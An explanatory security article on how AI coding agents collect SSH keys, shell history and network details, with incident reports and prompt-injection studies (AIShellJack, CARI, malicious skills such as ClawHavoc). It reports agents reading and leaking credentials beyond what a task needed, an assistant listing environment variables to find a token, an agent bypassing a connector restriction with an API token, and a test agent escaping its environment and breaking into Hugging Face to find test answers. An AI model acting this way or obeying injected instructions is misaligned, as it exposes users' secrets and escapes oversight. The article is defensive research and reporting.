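# How AI agents collect SSH keys, shell history and network details from local files, and how to limit it

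## What an agent can read on a developer's machine, and what it reveals

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and acts on the results. Programmers use agents to fix bugs, run tests and set up servers. Some agents, such as OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, run in a terminal on the programmer's own computer. Besides source code, that computer usually holds keys for logging in to other machines and a record of past commands, and it often has a live connection to a company's private network. An agent can access all of this unless someone has restricted it.

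SSH keys matter most. SSH (Secure Shell) is the usual way to log in to a remote machine, and many programmers also use it to send code to a host such as GitHub. A user who sets it up creates a pair of keys, puts the public key on the remote machine, and keeps the private key in a file on their own computer. The remote machine lets in anyone who can prove they have the private key, including someone who copied the file.

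### From the disk to the model

The model produces text, and a surrounding program called the harness turns some of that text into actions, so the model never accesses the disk directly. In Anthropic's words, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The harness also supplies the tools, checks permissions and keeps the cycle of text and actions going.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that cycle for Codex CLI. The harness puts the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model either replies with a final message, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call, typically a shell command. If the model requests a command, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the user sees an answer.

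In Bolin's example, the model issues a command to read a project's README file. The harness runs the command and puts the README's text in the command output field of its next request to OpenAI's API. If the command read a private key instead, the harness would send the key the same way, because it handles a key file like any other text.

The key also goes out more than once. Codex CLI resends the whole conversation with each request, partly so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it between requests. A file that the agent read in the first minute therefore stays in every later request until the conversation grows too long and the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

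Where the requests go depends on who runs the model. Bolin notes that users can point Codex CLI at a different endpoint, so a company with a model on its own servers can keep the contents in-house. With a hosted model, they go to the provider. Anthropic's *Data usage* lists "all user prompts and model outputs" among the data that Claude Code sends over the network. This includes file contents, because what the agent reads becomes part of the prompt. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that the context window, the text the model has before it at any moment, holds file contents and command outputs along with the conversation. Anthropic is more explicit about another product, Claude Science. *How Claude Science works with your data* lists the contents of files Claude has read and the output of commands among the data each request carries.

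How long the provider keeps the text depends on the account. For Claude Code, Anthropic says it keeps data for 30 days under standard commercial terms. The same period applies to consumers who don't let the company use their data to improve its models, but for those who do, it is five years. Some enterprise customers can arrange for no retention. If the provider retains a session that included a private key, it holds a copy of the key that the owner can't simply delete.

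### Why file permissions do not help

Many developers reasonably believe that their keys are already protected. SSH refuses to use a private key that other users of the machine can read, so the file normally has Unix permission mode 0600. The 6 lets the owner read and write the file, and the two zeros after it give the owner's group and everyone else no access.

The problem is that an operating system identifies a file's owner only by user ID. According to the GNU C Library manual, the system compares the user ID of the process (the running program) with that of the file's owner, and applies the owner's permissions if they match. The Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)* gives the same rule. The check does not depend on which program makes the request, or on whether a person or a model chose the command.

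A program that a developer starts carries the developer's user ID, and so, normally, does every program that it starts in turn. The harness therefore runs as the developer, as does each command that the model requests. Mode 0600 does its proper job, which is to keep out other accounts on the same machine, and the agent passes because it isn't another account. (If it ran under an account of its own, the same mode would keep it out.)

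Vendors acknowledge that an agent can have the same access as its user. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* (2025) includes this in its definition of a computer use agent, which acts "with the same access and permissions as the signed-in user". Anthropic tells Claude Code users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." This access can include the harness's own credentials. On Linux, Claude Code stores its API keys and tokens in a file with mode 0600, which any unrestricted command run by the harness can read because it runs as the file's owner.

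Skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that add abilities to an agent, inherit the same rights. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that executes the bundled scripts with the user's local privileges. It also cautions against sweeping claims, because the same skill runs inside a sandbox (a boundary that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces) through Anthropic's hosted interface, but with full rights on the host under Claude Code. What an agent can reach therefore depends on the particular installation, and Claude Code has since gained isolation modes of its own.

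Harnesses add their own checks to the limits of the user's account. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the file tools ask for approval before reading outside the folder where the session started. However, a set of read-only commands, including the standard one for printing a file, runs without asking. Anthropic also points out that the folder boundary "is a permission prompt", so a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. In Auto mode, the default for interactive terminal sessions, a second model reviews actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. These checks may well stop a careless read of a key, but once they let a request through, the operating system limits it only by the permissions of the user's account.

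### The .ssh directory, the shell history and the network settings

A secret, such as a private key, password or token, grants access to whoever holds it. Other information, such as a server's name, only makes secrets easier to use. A rough test is whether replacing the item would lock somebody out. Replacing a stolen key locks out the thief, but renaming a server because its name leaked wouldn't lock out anyone who had a key to it.

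The .ssh directory in the user's home folder contains both private keys and information about the servers the user connects to. The keys are usually stored under standard names; Sortix's copy of the ssh manual lists id_rsa, id_ed25519 and several others. Anyone who reads a key that has no passphrase (a password that encrypts the key file) can use it, but the key doesn't list the servers that accept it.

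The SSH config and known_hosts files, which tend to be stored next to a user's keys, list servers the user connects to. In the config file, the user gives each server a short name and sets its address, user name and key, so a well-kept file shows which key opens which server. SSH adds an entry to known_hosts when the user accepts a new server, so that it can detect later changes in the server's identity. Over time, the file becomes a list of the machines the user has visited. ImperialViolet's *OpenSSH* (2005), a blog post on a new release of the most widely used SSH software, called this "probably not a big problem", but Linux Audit's *Audit SSH configurations* says it gives a "picture" of the network, which made it easy for worms to spread between systems.

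That 2005 release could replace the host names in known_hosts with hashes, scrambled values that cannot be turned back into names directly, but the option is off by default and helps less than it seems to. The manual used to say that hashed names "do not reveal identifying information" if the file leaks, until OpenSSH's *upstream* (2020) changed this to "do not visually reveal". The weaker wording is accurate because anyone with a list of likely names can hash each one and look for a match. Hashing known_hosts also leaves other files unprotected. Soon after the option appeared, Aton (2005) wrote to the developers' mailing list in *hashing Hosts in ssh_config file* that the same hosts were still in plain text in the config file, which seemed to defeat the purpose.

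The second kind of data is shell history, the file in which a command shell saves what the user types. On Linux and macOS this is .bash_history or .zsh_history in the home folder, and for PowerShell on Windows it is a text file deep in the user's profile. MITRE ATT&CK's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020), in its entry on shell history, gives the typical length as the last 1,000 commands. A developer's history shows which servers she logged in to and under which user name, which databases she queried and which unusual port numbers she had to type. Most of these details are not secrets. But people also type passwords as part of a command, and the shell saves those too, so a history file can hold passwords its owner has forgotten.

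The third kind, network details, comes from the operating system's live state rather than from stored files. Any ordinary user can list the machine's network interfaces, their addresses and the routes that traffic takes. On a home network this reveals little, because millions of other households use the same private address. It reveals more when the machine is connected to a VPN (virtual private network), which links it to a remote private network over the internet. The VPN normally appears as an extra interface with an address from the company's internal range, along with a route to the addresses behind it. These details grant no access, but they show that the laptop is currently inside a network that outsiders cannot reach.

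### An invented example

Suppose Mara, a developer, works from home, and an unrestricted agent on her laptop has read three things. The first is her only private key, which has no passphrase. The second is a line in her shell history that logs in to build01.corp.example as the user "deploy". The command names no key file, so SSH would have tried the default keys, and she has only one. The third is the network table, which shows a VPN interface with the address 10.20.0.7 and a route that sends traffic for addresses beginning with 10.20 through it. The name build01 resolves to 10.20.4.15, which is in that range.

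None of these is alarming alone, but together they give an agent a key, a user name, a server that very probably accepts the key, and an open path to that server. A login could still fail if the server is down, a firewall blocks the connection, or Mara's colleagues have recently removed her key. The agent could find out with a single login attempt.

Now take the key away, or encrypt it with a strong passphrase. The reader of the other two items knows that the firm has a build server, what its internal address is and which account deploys to it. An attacker could use that to write a convincing email or to aim some other stolen credential. It does not open the server. (A key that Mara has unlocked for the day in ssh-agent, the standard program that holds keys in memory, is a separate matter.)

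Removing the history line instead leaves the key working and the network open, but the agent has to find the server. This protects less than one would hope, because the config file and known_hosts may name the server anyway. If they don't, the route still narrows the search to 65,536 addresses, out of nearly 18 million in the ranges that private networks use. Trying them one by one is slow, and an alert administrator might notice. But if a hashed known_hosts file holds the server's numerical address, a computer can test all 65,536 candidates against it in well under a second without sending anything over the network. And if the same key opens Mara's account at a public code host, no search is necessary, since there are only a few large ones to try.

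The effect of taking away the network table depends on whether the agent loses only the information or the connection too. If the VPN stays up and the agent never looks at the table, little changes. It can attempt the login and learn from the result what the table would have shown, though the attempt may leave an entry in a log. If Mara disconnects the VPN, the login fails from her laptop and from anywhere else outside the firm. But the key will work again when she reconnects the next morning, or for an intruder who gets into the network another way.

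A defender who can protect only one of the three should protect the SSH key, because the host name and network table give an attacker no access without it. An attacker who has the key but lacks the host name needs more time, and one who lacks the network table mostly just has to guess.

### What MITRE ATT&CK calls these things

Security teams will find this subject under other names in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used. The catalogue numbers each technique and groups them by the attacker's goal.

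| Technique | Purpose | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Private Keys (T1552.004) | Credential Access | Searching for key and certificate files, by file extension or in the usual directories such as .ssh |
| Shell History (T1552.003) | Credential Access | Searching the record of typed commands for passwords and other credentials |
| System Network Configuration Discovery (T1016) | Discovery | Looking up addresses, interfaces and routes |

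The catalogue's distinction between access and discovery roughly matches the one between secrets and helpful information. *Reading bash command history file*, Palo Alto Networks' description of an alert in one of its security products, also files shell history under Credential Access. Network settings come under Discovery, and MITRE ATT&CK's *System Network Configuration Discovery* (2017) says that attackers use them to work out what access they have within the network and what to do next. The shell history entry covers credentials but doesn't mention the host names in the same file, which mattered most in Mara's case. A team that labels an incident with only these three numbers could overlook the host names.

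Attackers were collecting private keys and shell history before AI agents existed. The entry on private keys in MITRE ATT&CK's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020) lists 23 tools, groups and campaigns, several of them from 2026. Kinsing, malware that attacks container servers, appears under both private keys and shell history.

### Collection, exfiltration and use

The word "stolen" can refer to three different events. Collection is reading and gathering data on the machine. Exfiltration is sending that data off the machine to someone not entitled to it. Use is logging in somewhere with the key. Two cases from the ATT&CK entry on private keys show that these events can happen separately. The malware Troll Stealer compressed a copy of the victim's .ssh folder and later sent it to its operators. The group Rocke used private keys it found on an infected machine to spread a cryptocurrency miner through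 the network, without needing to send the keys off the machine first.

A defender can interrupt collection, exfiltration or use, each with different tools. Collection fails if the key is not in a readable file, or if a sandbox hides the file from the agent. Exfiltration fails if the agent's commands cannot contact unknown addresses. Blocking those connections would have hindered Troll Stealer, but not necessarily Rocke, whose targets were on the same network. Use fails if the key needs a passphrase that the thief lacks, or if the server no longer accepts it. Making the server reject the key still works after the key has been collected and exfiltrated, which is why replacing the key is the standard response to a leak.

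An agent that uses a hosted model sends the provider what it reads, which makes collection harder to separate from exfiltration. Under the definition above, this is not exfiltration, at least where the user has accepted the provider's terms and the employer allows the service. A rule that blocks unknown addresses will not stop the transfer, since the agent cannot work without its connection to the model.

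An agent can also use an SSH key without reading it. It has the user's permissions, so it can run the ssh program, which reads the key file and logs in. The key's text never enters the model's context, so a later search of the session's records for text resembling a private key would find nothing.

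## Collection without an attacker: agents that search for credentials and tools that upload files

An agent can collect secrets even when nobody is trying to steal them. Sometimes the model requests a password or token because it would help with the task. Sometimes the harness sends files the model never requested to the company that makes the harness. These uploads can be harder to trace later, because the agent transcript, the local record of a session's prompts, commands and output, should include files the model read but might not include files the harness uploaded by itself.

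### Searching for a credential to finish a task

Suppose Mara, the developer with the build server, asks her agent why logins to build01 have started to fail. An experienced colleague would check which key SSH offers, when a login last worked, and whether the VPN is connected. An agent making the same checks reads the .ssh directory, the shell history and the routing table within a minute or two, for a good reason. It doesn't need to open the private key, because the public key identifies the pair. But if it prints every file in .ssh, the private key goes into the prompt too.

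In November 2026, the security vendor NordLayer reported a case of an AI coding assistant reading more than it needed, though from a configuration file rather than SSH keys. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality assurance engineer asked the assistant to examine some proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed it to an access token for the code host GitLab in an environment configuration file. The same file held production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant needed only the GitLab token, but it read the whole file, and everything in it went to an external AI service.

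The assistant did this in 10 separate sessions over three weeks. Vakaris Noreika, a cybersecurity expert at NordLayer, partly blamed the repetition on agents not carrying rules over from one session to the next. But the project's instructions were present in every session and kept directing the assistant to the same file.

Then the assistant started work in a fresh copy of the project, which lacked the file. Instead of asking the engineer for the token, it listed all of the computer's environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Developers often use them to pass secrets, and the list contained more passwords and credentials. Afterwards the assistant wrote, "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output… I'd rotate them." It was right to recommend rotation, which means replacing a secret and making the old one useless.

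The assistant was only partly responsible for this. The project's instructions pointed it to the file, and whoever put production passwords next to a GitLab token made the leak much larger. The assistant seems more responsible for listing the environment variables, because the account includes no instruction to do so. A rule protecting the configuration file would not have prevented that listing, because a program can read environment variables without opening a file.

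Outsiders cannot check this account, because NordLayer observed the sessions with its own product, AI Scout, and TechRadar's report names neither the company involved nor the assistant. Still, the software need not have behaved unusually, since tools that read files usually return the whole file, and the standard command for environment variables lists all of them.

NordLayer also described an employee whose assistant could not read pages in Confluence, a documentation system, through the company's official connection. The employee suggested using an API token to get around the restriction, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. The assistant had no information about the company rules that would have led it to object.

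### Tests and incidents beyond ordinary coding

Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke them* (2026) describes an experiment by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets. GitGuardian tested how an agent behaves when its prompt doesn't mention credentials. The researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository, some in configuration files, some in old commits and some on side branches. They then ran an agent built on ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The agent had no dedicated secret scanner. Some prompts told it to look for exposed secrets, while others only asked it to assess the repository's security.

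In every run where the agent investigated the repository, it found eight of the nine credentials. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt didn't mention credentials. It also recovered an AWS key that had been removed one commit after it was added. The model then declined to use any of the credentials, so the test shows only that it could find them.

This is limited evidence about everyday work, because ARTEX exists to find weaknesses and anyone assessing a repository's security would look for exposed passwords. An agent told to fix a date format might never look for them. However, ARTEX found the credentials with git and a text search program, which ordinary coding agents also have. GitGuardian's survey of roughly 45 attack frameworks found only four that connect the agent to a secret scanner. A company therefore can't assume that its agents are unable to find secrets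 just because they have no dedicated tool for it.

Anthropic reported in the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, that earlier versions of the model had searched for credentials.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an agent's hacking ability when the agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to the security company Elastic, the local files that the agent obtained from a machine processing datasets included environment secrets and source code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent also obtained cloud and cluster credentials and a limited set of internal datasets.

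The agent had also stored some of its haul in two repositories that anyone could open. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), an analysis by another security company, describes the contents:

- a temporary AWS credential, several platform tokens, a token for a software registry and a database credential with no expiry date
- configuration data from across the cluster, including the settings of an internal automation service
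- the notes, session transcript and error log of an AI agent that had taken an earlier security evaluation

Neither Hugging Face nor HiddenLayer lists SSH private keys, shell history or network interface details, so the incident is not a documented case of an agent gathering all three. It also doesn't show that the agent ignored them, because HiddenLayer's material covers only one day of a five-day campaign and a significant part of it is encrypted. The agent was also on servers that run automated jobs. People rarely type commands on such machines, so there may have been little shell history to take, and a developer's laptop would have held different files.

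### What Grok Build uploaded

In all these cases, the model chose the commands that collected the data. Grok Build, however, a terminal coding agent made by xAI (also called SpaceXAI), sent files that its model had not opened. The independent researcher cereblab recorded the traffic of version 0.2.93 in July 2026 (*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, 2026).

Grok Build encrypts what it sends, so cereblab routed its traffic through a proxy on the same computer that decrypted, saved and forwarded each request. The test repository contained nothing of value, and each file in it included a unique string that would identify the file in the recorded traffic. One file imitated a .env file, where many projects keep secrets, and held a fake API key and a fake database password.

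The recordings showed two channels. The model channel carried the conversation. When Grok Build read the file of fake secrets, both values appeared word for word in a request to the model, as one would expect from the way a harness works. But the harness also packed the same text into an archive of the session and uploaded it through a separate storage channel. xAI's server accepted the archive, so the company received the secrets once for the model to process and once more for storage. cereblab saw no sign that the software had masked them. (The fake values did not look like real keys, so the test can't rule out a filter that recognises common key formats.)

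The storage channel carried far more than session archives. cereblab filled a repository with 12 GB of random data and ran Grok Build in it. The model channel carried 192 KB in five requests. By the time cereblab stopped recording, the storage channel had carried 5.10 GiB, mostly in 73 pieces of about 75 MB, and the server had accepted every piece. Random data can't be compressed to fit in 192 KB, so the model cannot have read the uploaded files. The uploads also continued after the account reached its free usage limit and the server began refusing requests to the model, which shows that they did not depend on the model.

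Some press reports simplified these figures. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* put the upload at about 26,000 times what the coding task required. cereblab's byte counts give a ratio of about 27,800 between the two channels, but nobody measured how much data the task required.

Upload volume alone doesn't show whether a particular file left the machine, so cereblab planted a marker in one file of a real codebase and told the agent to reply "OK" and not to read or open any files. Grok Build uploaded about 152 KB in git's bundle format, which packs a repository and its history into a single file. cereblab extracted the bundle from the recorded traffic and cloned it. The clone contained all 47 files, including the marked one with its marker intact, and the full history of four commits. The same test on a second, unrelated repository gave the same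 result.

In an earlier run with a similar prompt, the marker from an unread file did not appear in the model channel. The model appears to have done as it was asked, but the harness still uploaded the repository.

Uploading the commit history is more serious than uploading only the current files because, as The Hacker News pointed out, a password that a developer committed and later deleted is still in the old commits. A developer could check every current file in the project, find no secrets and still have sent one to xAI.

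### What the recordings do not prove

cereblab published a list of gaps in the evidence, which is unusually helpful. The recordings show that data left the computer and that xAI's server accepted it, but not that xAI trained a model on it. The large test ended before all 12 GB had gone out. cereblab also ran smaller tests, in which the volume of the uploads grew with the size of the repository, but did not keep the logs. The researcher found no description of the uploads in the installation script or quickstart guide, without having searched all of xAI's documentation.

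It is also unclear whether Grok Build uploaded files that git ignores, which often include a developer's .env file, ignored so that nobody commits it by accident. In cereblab's tests, the file of fake secrets was part of the repository, and the researcher made no claim about ignored files. The Hacker News stated that the bundle left out ignored files that had never been committed. Git bundles do work that way, but Grok Build also had other ways of packing files, so developers shouldn't rely on this to protect secrets in ignored files.

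cereblab also withdrew an earlier conclusion. A tool that measured the network traffic of a single process had shown less than 1 MB, which suggested that the large uploads were failing. In reality a separate process was sending the data, and some of it went directly to Google's servers, where xAI rented its storage. A security team that monitors only an agent's main process, or only connections to its maker, could make the same mistake.

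### The claim about SSH keys

A code repository does not normally contain the user's .ssh directory, so cereblab's recordings don't show an SSH key leaving anyone's machine. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who ran Grok Build in a home directory and reported seeing it upload "my SSH keys, my password manager database" and much else. Willison presents this as one user's report, with no recording of the traffic to support it.

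A comment on cereblab's analysis gives some indirect support to the report about SSH keys. A user called wetlink described Grok Build's logs on another computer, which contained 339 entries for queued codebase uploads from four repositories. In one session, the program recorded the user's entire home directory as the repository path. So the tool could treat a home directory as a project, which must be possible for the report to be true.

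But an entry in the queue shows only that the program prepared an upload, not that the upload arrived or that the archive included the .ssh directory. cereblab had refused to treat even an emptied queue as proof, because the queue empties whether an upload succeeds or fails. The report is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. Someone who ran this version in their home directory still has no reason to wait for proof before replacing their SSH keys, since replacing a few takes less than an hour.

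### How xAI responded

On July 13, Grok Build stopped uploading to storage, although cereblab was still running the same version. The Hacker News reports that cereblab repeated the test six times without seeing an upload. xAI's server had begun sending the program a setting that disabled codebase uploads, and another developer found the same setting on his account. A separate analysis found the upload code still present in version 0.2.99, so xAI could have turned uploads back on the same way it turned them off, without users installing anything.

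xAI responded on X rather than in a security advisory. It said that it never keeps code from customers with zero-data-retention agreements, and that other users could turn off retention with a privacy command. Elon Musk promised to delete all user data uploaded until then. cereblab tested the privacy command and found that it controls how long xAI keeps data, not what Grok Build sends. In a note dated July 14, the researcher added that nobody had yet confirmed that the deletion was complete.

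xAI also maintained that it had respected users' choices when they disabled data upload. This seems to conflict with another of cereblab's results. The researcher had switched off a setting called "Improve the model" before the run in which the bundle went out, and the server still reported uploads as enabled. However, that setting governs training. A different one, in a local configuration file, did block codebase uploads when wetlink tested it, even when other settings told the program to upload. Both accounts can be true, then, but a user had to know about a setting that cereblab had not found in the quickstart guide.

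xAI later published Grok Build's source code. Willison found remnants of the upload code in it, including a function for uploading session data that now only returns an error. Outsiders can now inspect the current program, but its publication does not show why xAI collected whole repositories. The Hacker News and Axios both reported that it was still unknown how many users were affected and how long xAI kept the data.

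### Other coding tools

Grok Build may be an exception. The Hacker News also reported that when cereblab compared it with other agents, Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Google's Gemini sent none while idle, but it reached a usage limit before finishing a realistic task, so that result is incomplete.

Uploads that nobody requested also occur outside terminal agents. CodeAudit AI is an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor that offers AI code review. The security researcher Zargarov found in *Vibe Coding VS Code Extension Monitors All Developer Activity* that it monitors every edit in the workspace from the moment it starts. When a developer pastes in more than roughly 50 characters, the extension uploads the text to its own server over an unencrypted connection, even if the developer has never used the AI review. An SSH private key is several hundred characters long,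 so pasting one into a file would upload it. Deleting the key a second later would not prevent the upload. The extension also keeps a local log of text that the developer has typed, pasted or deleted.

### Why an instruction not to read a file is not enough

Many developers add a line to the project's instructions telling the agent to leave certain files alone. The line is worth including because models often comply, but it is only text in the prompt, and the operating system doesn't enforce it. Noreika said that agents sometimes do things they were specifically instructed not to do. An attacker can also override the instruction with text hidden in a web page or file, which is called prompt injection.

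An instruction that names only the configuration file doesn't cover the environment variables, the shell history or an old commit, so an agent can follow it exactly and still find the same password. After the file went missing, NordLayer's assistant collected more credentials than the project's instructions had pointed it to.

When the harness uploads files, instructions to the model can't prevent it, however well the model follows them. The prompt in cereblab's test was very clear, but it was addressed to the model, and the upload code ran independently of the model. A setting that blocks the upload can work, as wetlink's test showed, but the user then depends on that setting still working after every update to the vendor's software.

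Defenders therefore need limits that work whatever the prompt contains. One is a sandbox that hides the .ssh directory from both the harness and the commands the model requests. If the sandbox covers only the commands, the harness can still read and upload the files. Egress control, which limits the outside addresses a program can contact, is less precise here because Grok Build sent many of its storage uploads to the same host it needs for model requests.

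The folder where a developer starts the agent also affects which files it uploads. If the user who reported losing SSH keys had started Grok Build in a project folder, the .ssh directory would have been outside the folder that the harness packed for upload.

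## Collection under an attacker's instructions

In most of the cases so far, no outsider was trying to obtain the secrets. An attacker who does want them has four main ways to make an agent collect them. They can hide instructions in text the agent reads, publish a malicious skill, run malware that starts an agent already on the machine, or, if they are entitled to use the agent, ask it for the secrets directly.

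An attacker who uses hidden text needs control of only a single file or one server's replies. Malware has to be running under the developer's account already, so it can read the keys without an agent.

### Instructions hidden in files and tool output

Prompt injection works because the developer's request, the project's README and a server's error message all go into the same prompt, and the model can't reliably tell which to follow. An attacker who controls any of that text can add an instruction to look for SSH keys.

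For the attack to work, the agent must then read the text, and the model must treat it as an instruction and request a command. The harness must run that command, with or without the developer's approval, and the agent's account must have access to the file. An attacker who wants the key itself must also get it off the machine.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, tested the early part of this chain with a framework called AIShellJack. They wrote 314 payloads, which were hidden instructions to perform actions from Atomic Red Team, a public collection of tests that security teams run to check their detection tools. The payloads covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK. The researchers removed giveaway words such as "steal" and put each payload in a coding rules file, which tells an agent what style and structure a project should follow. Developers often copy these files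 from public collections. The researchers then asked the editor to refactor a project according to the rules.

The tests covered five combinations of editor and model on a TypeScript project, with every command approved automatically. The last two columns show the payloads written to obtain private keys and shell history.

| Editor and model | All 314 payloads | Private keys | Shell history |
|---|---|---|---|
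| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| GitHub Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% | 4 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| GitHub Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

(The paper gives both figures for Cursor with Gemini.) Copilot with Gemini resisted more than half of all payloads but followed three of the four that concerned private keys. The results show that every combination could be led to look for keys and history. However, the samples of four and two payloads are tiny, and the researchers ran each test only once, so the results don't show which combination is safest.

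Liu and colleagues tested Cursor on five projects, letting it choose its own model. Payloads in ATT&CK's Discovery category, which includes network settings, succeeded in 255 of 280 runs (91.1%). The paper doesn't give a separate result for network interfaces, but its command log shows that the standard Linux tool for listing interfaces and routes ran between one and seven times per project.

A program counted an attack as successful if the commands the agent ran matched at least a fifth of the parts of the command the payload was meant to produce. Two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. They agreed with the program in 99.1% of cases and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had run in full, so the loose test didn't distort the totals much. But a search for private keys counted as a success whether or not it found a usable key.

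In most of the failed attacks, the agent either ran no commands or ran only those that the refactoring needed. In fewer than 3% of tests, it began the attack but failed to finish. The test setup had removed the developer's chance to object, so nearly all the resistance came from the model ignoring the instruction at the start.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the attacker's requests were worded. Of 20 payloads from the Collection category, between 0 and 19 succeeded when the researchers varied how they presented the same requests. An attacker can test different wordings on their own copy of the editor before publishing one. Changing what the developer asked for mattered far less, with 15 to 19 successes, so developers can't avoid the attack by phrasing their requests carefully.

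Forbidding terminal commands did not help much either. When Liu and colleagues told the agent to write the commands into the project's source code instead, it produced a file with the malicious content in 277 of 314 attempts. The developer would then run that file as part of ordinary work.

### An error message that asks for a key

The models in AIShellJack date from May 2025. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) is a more recent test that covers both SSH keys and network addresses and has a stricter measure of success. It studies an attacker who controls a running service that the agent has to contact, such as a backend maintained by another team. When the agent's request fails, the service returns an error message that presents the attacker's instruction as a step in the repair. The attacker doesn't have to place anything on the developer's machine beforehand.

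The researchers built the same small to-do application in four programming languages and asked agents to fix a failing test. They tested five models, with 15 trials for each combination of model, language and attack. An SSH key trial counted as a success only if the exact fake key reached a designated test server. This happened in 294 of 300 trials, and all six failures involved GPT-5.4-mini. The agents collected an IP address in all 300 trials of that attack, although the address only had to appear in their output.

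Those trials used a simple research harness. Fu and colleagues then tested two commercial agents in their default configurations on the Python version. Codex with GPT-5.4-mini sent the fake key in 93.3% of trials, the same rate as that model in the research harness. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent it in 60%, compared with 100% for that model in the harness. Both products leaked the IP address in every trial.

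Claude Code's harness therefore made key theft noticeably less likely, but nine of 15 attempts still succeeded, so it did not protect keys reliably. These rates may not apply directly to daily work because the application was small, the researchers sent the stolen data only to local test servers, and neither model was among the most capable available in October 2026.

Another of their experiments resembles the example of Mara, whose key became more useful alongside her network details. The malicious service based each message on what the agent had already done. It first requested the machine's local network identity, then information about name resolution and known hosts, and finally a credential. Three models each completed the whole sequence in all 15 of their trials. An attacker could use the same method to request a key only after learning that the machine is on an interesting network.

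Whether an agent follows an instruction also depends on where it finds it. Fu and colleagues put identical text in a debugging document, a log file and a live error message. GPT-5.4-mini followed it in 8.9%, 35.6% and 93.3% of trials respectively, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. These trials covered account information, API keys and file permissions, not SSH keys. AIShellJack also put its payloads in files, but those were coding rules files, which exist to give the agent instructions. A debugging document is only for reference, which may well explain its lower rates.

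Adding a general warning to the agent's standing instructions that tool output might contain unsafe instructions did little to stop attacks. They still succeeded in 94.7% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% with GPT-5.4-mini. A detailed policy against particular kinds of action cut these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then refused many comparable legitimate requests, completing only 60.7% and 20.7% of them.

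Codex and Claude Code never carried out the original instruction to add an attacker's public key to a mock list of keys accepted for login. When the researchers made the wording less explicit, the same attack succeeded in 33.3% of trials on Codex and 40.0% on Claude Code.

### Malicious skills

An attacker who uses a malicious skill controls a whole package that the developer has chosen to install. Without a sandbox, the skill has the developer's permissions. Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill can also act through sessions where the agent is already logged in.

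A skill's written instructions can tell the agent to find secrets such as keys and send them somewhere, but the model can still refuse. A skill can also include a script that collects and sends the secrets itself. The model normally sees only the script's output, so it can't refuse what the script does.

The largest early case, ClawHavoc, combined both methods. According to Li and colleagues, the company Koi Security began auditing ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills, in late January 2026 and disclosed the campaign on February 1. By February 5, the research team Antiy CERT had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had contributed 677. Some of the skills installed infostealers, malware that steals credentials and other valuable files, on macOS and Windows. The attackers took SSH private keys, API keys for language models, cryptocurrency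 wallets and passwords saved in browsers.

The attackers could publish easily because ClawHub accepted skills from any account more than a week old. They gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings. One malicious skill reached the top of its category. The figure of 1,184 counts packages, including any that nobody installed, so it doesn't measure the number of victims. Unit 42 also cites an estimate by Bitdefender, an antivirus company, that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first few weeks carried malicious payloads.

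Checking a skill before installing it would have caught some of these, but a skill can become malicious later. In July 2026, attackers used skills.sh, a registry run by the hosting company Vercel, to distribute copies of real skills under similar names. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, the copies stayed clean while they gained installs. The attackers then added instructions telling agents to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and database logins. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that the agents were told to package what they found with metadata about the machine, which would help an attacker work out where each key came from.

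One family of these skills reached more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity, the security company that found the campaign, stressed that this figure counts downloads, not people. Zenity had a commercial interest in the finding, since it announced its own free tool for testing skills at the same time. Li and colleagues report that the hosting platforms removed the skills within twelve hours of hearing about them. Copies survived in other repositories, on sites that had mirrored the listing and on the computers of everyone who had installed them. A skill is a folder of ordinary files, and the format gives marketplaces no way to withdraw copies that people already have.

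An attacker may not need to change the skill. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security published a skill whose files contained nothing malicious but directed the agent to a documentation page the researchers controlled. After people installed the skill, the researchers added their instructions to the page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. The skill had passed every scanner they tried, and comparing the installed files with the reviewed ones would have shown no difference.

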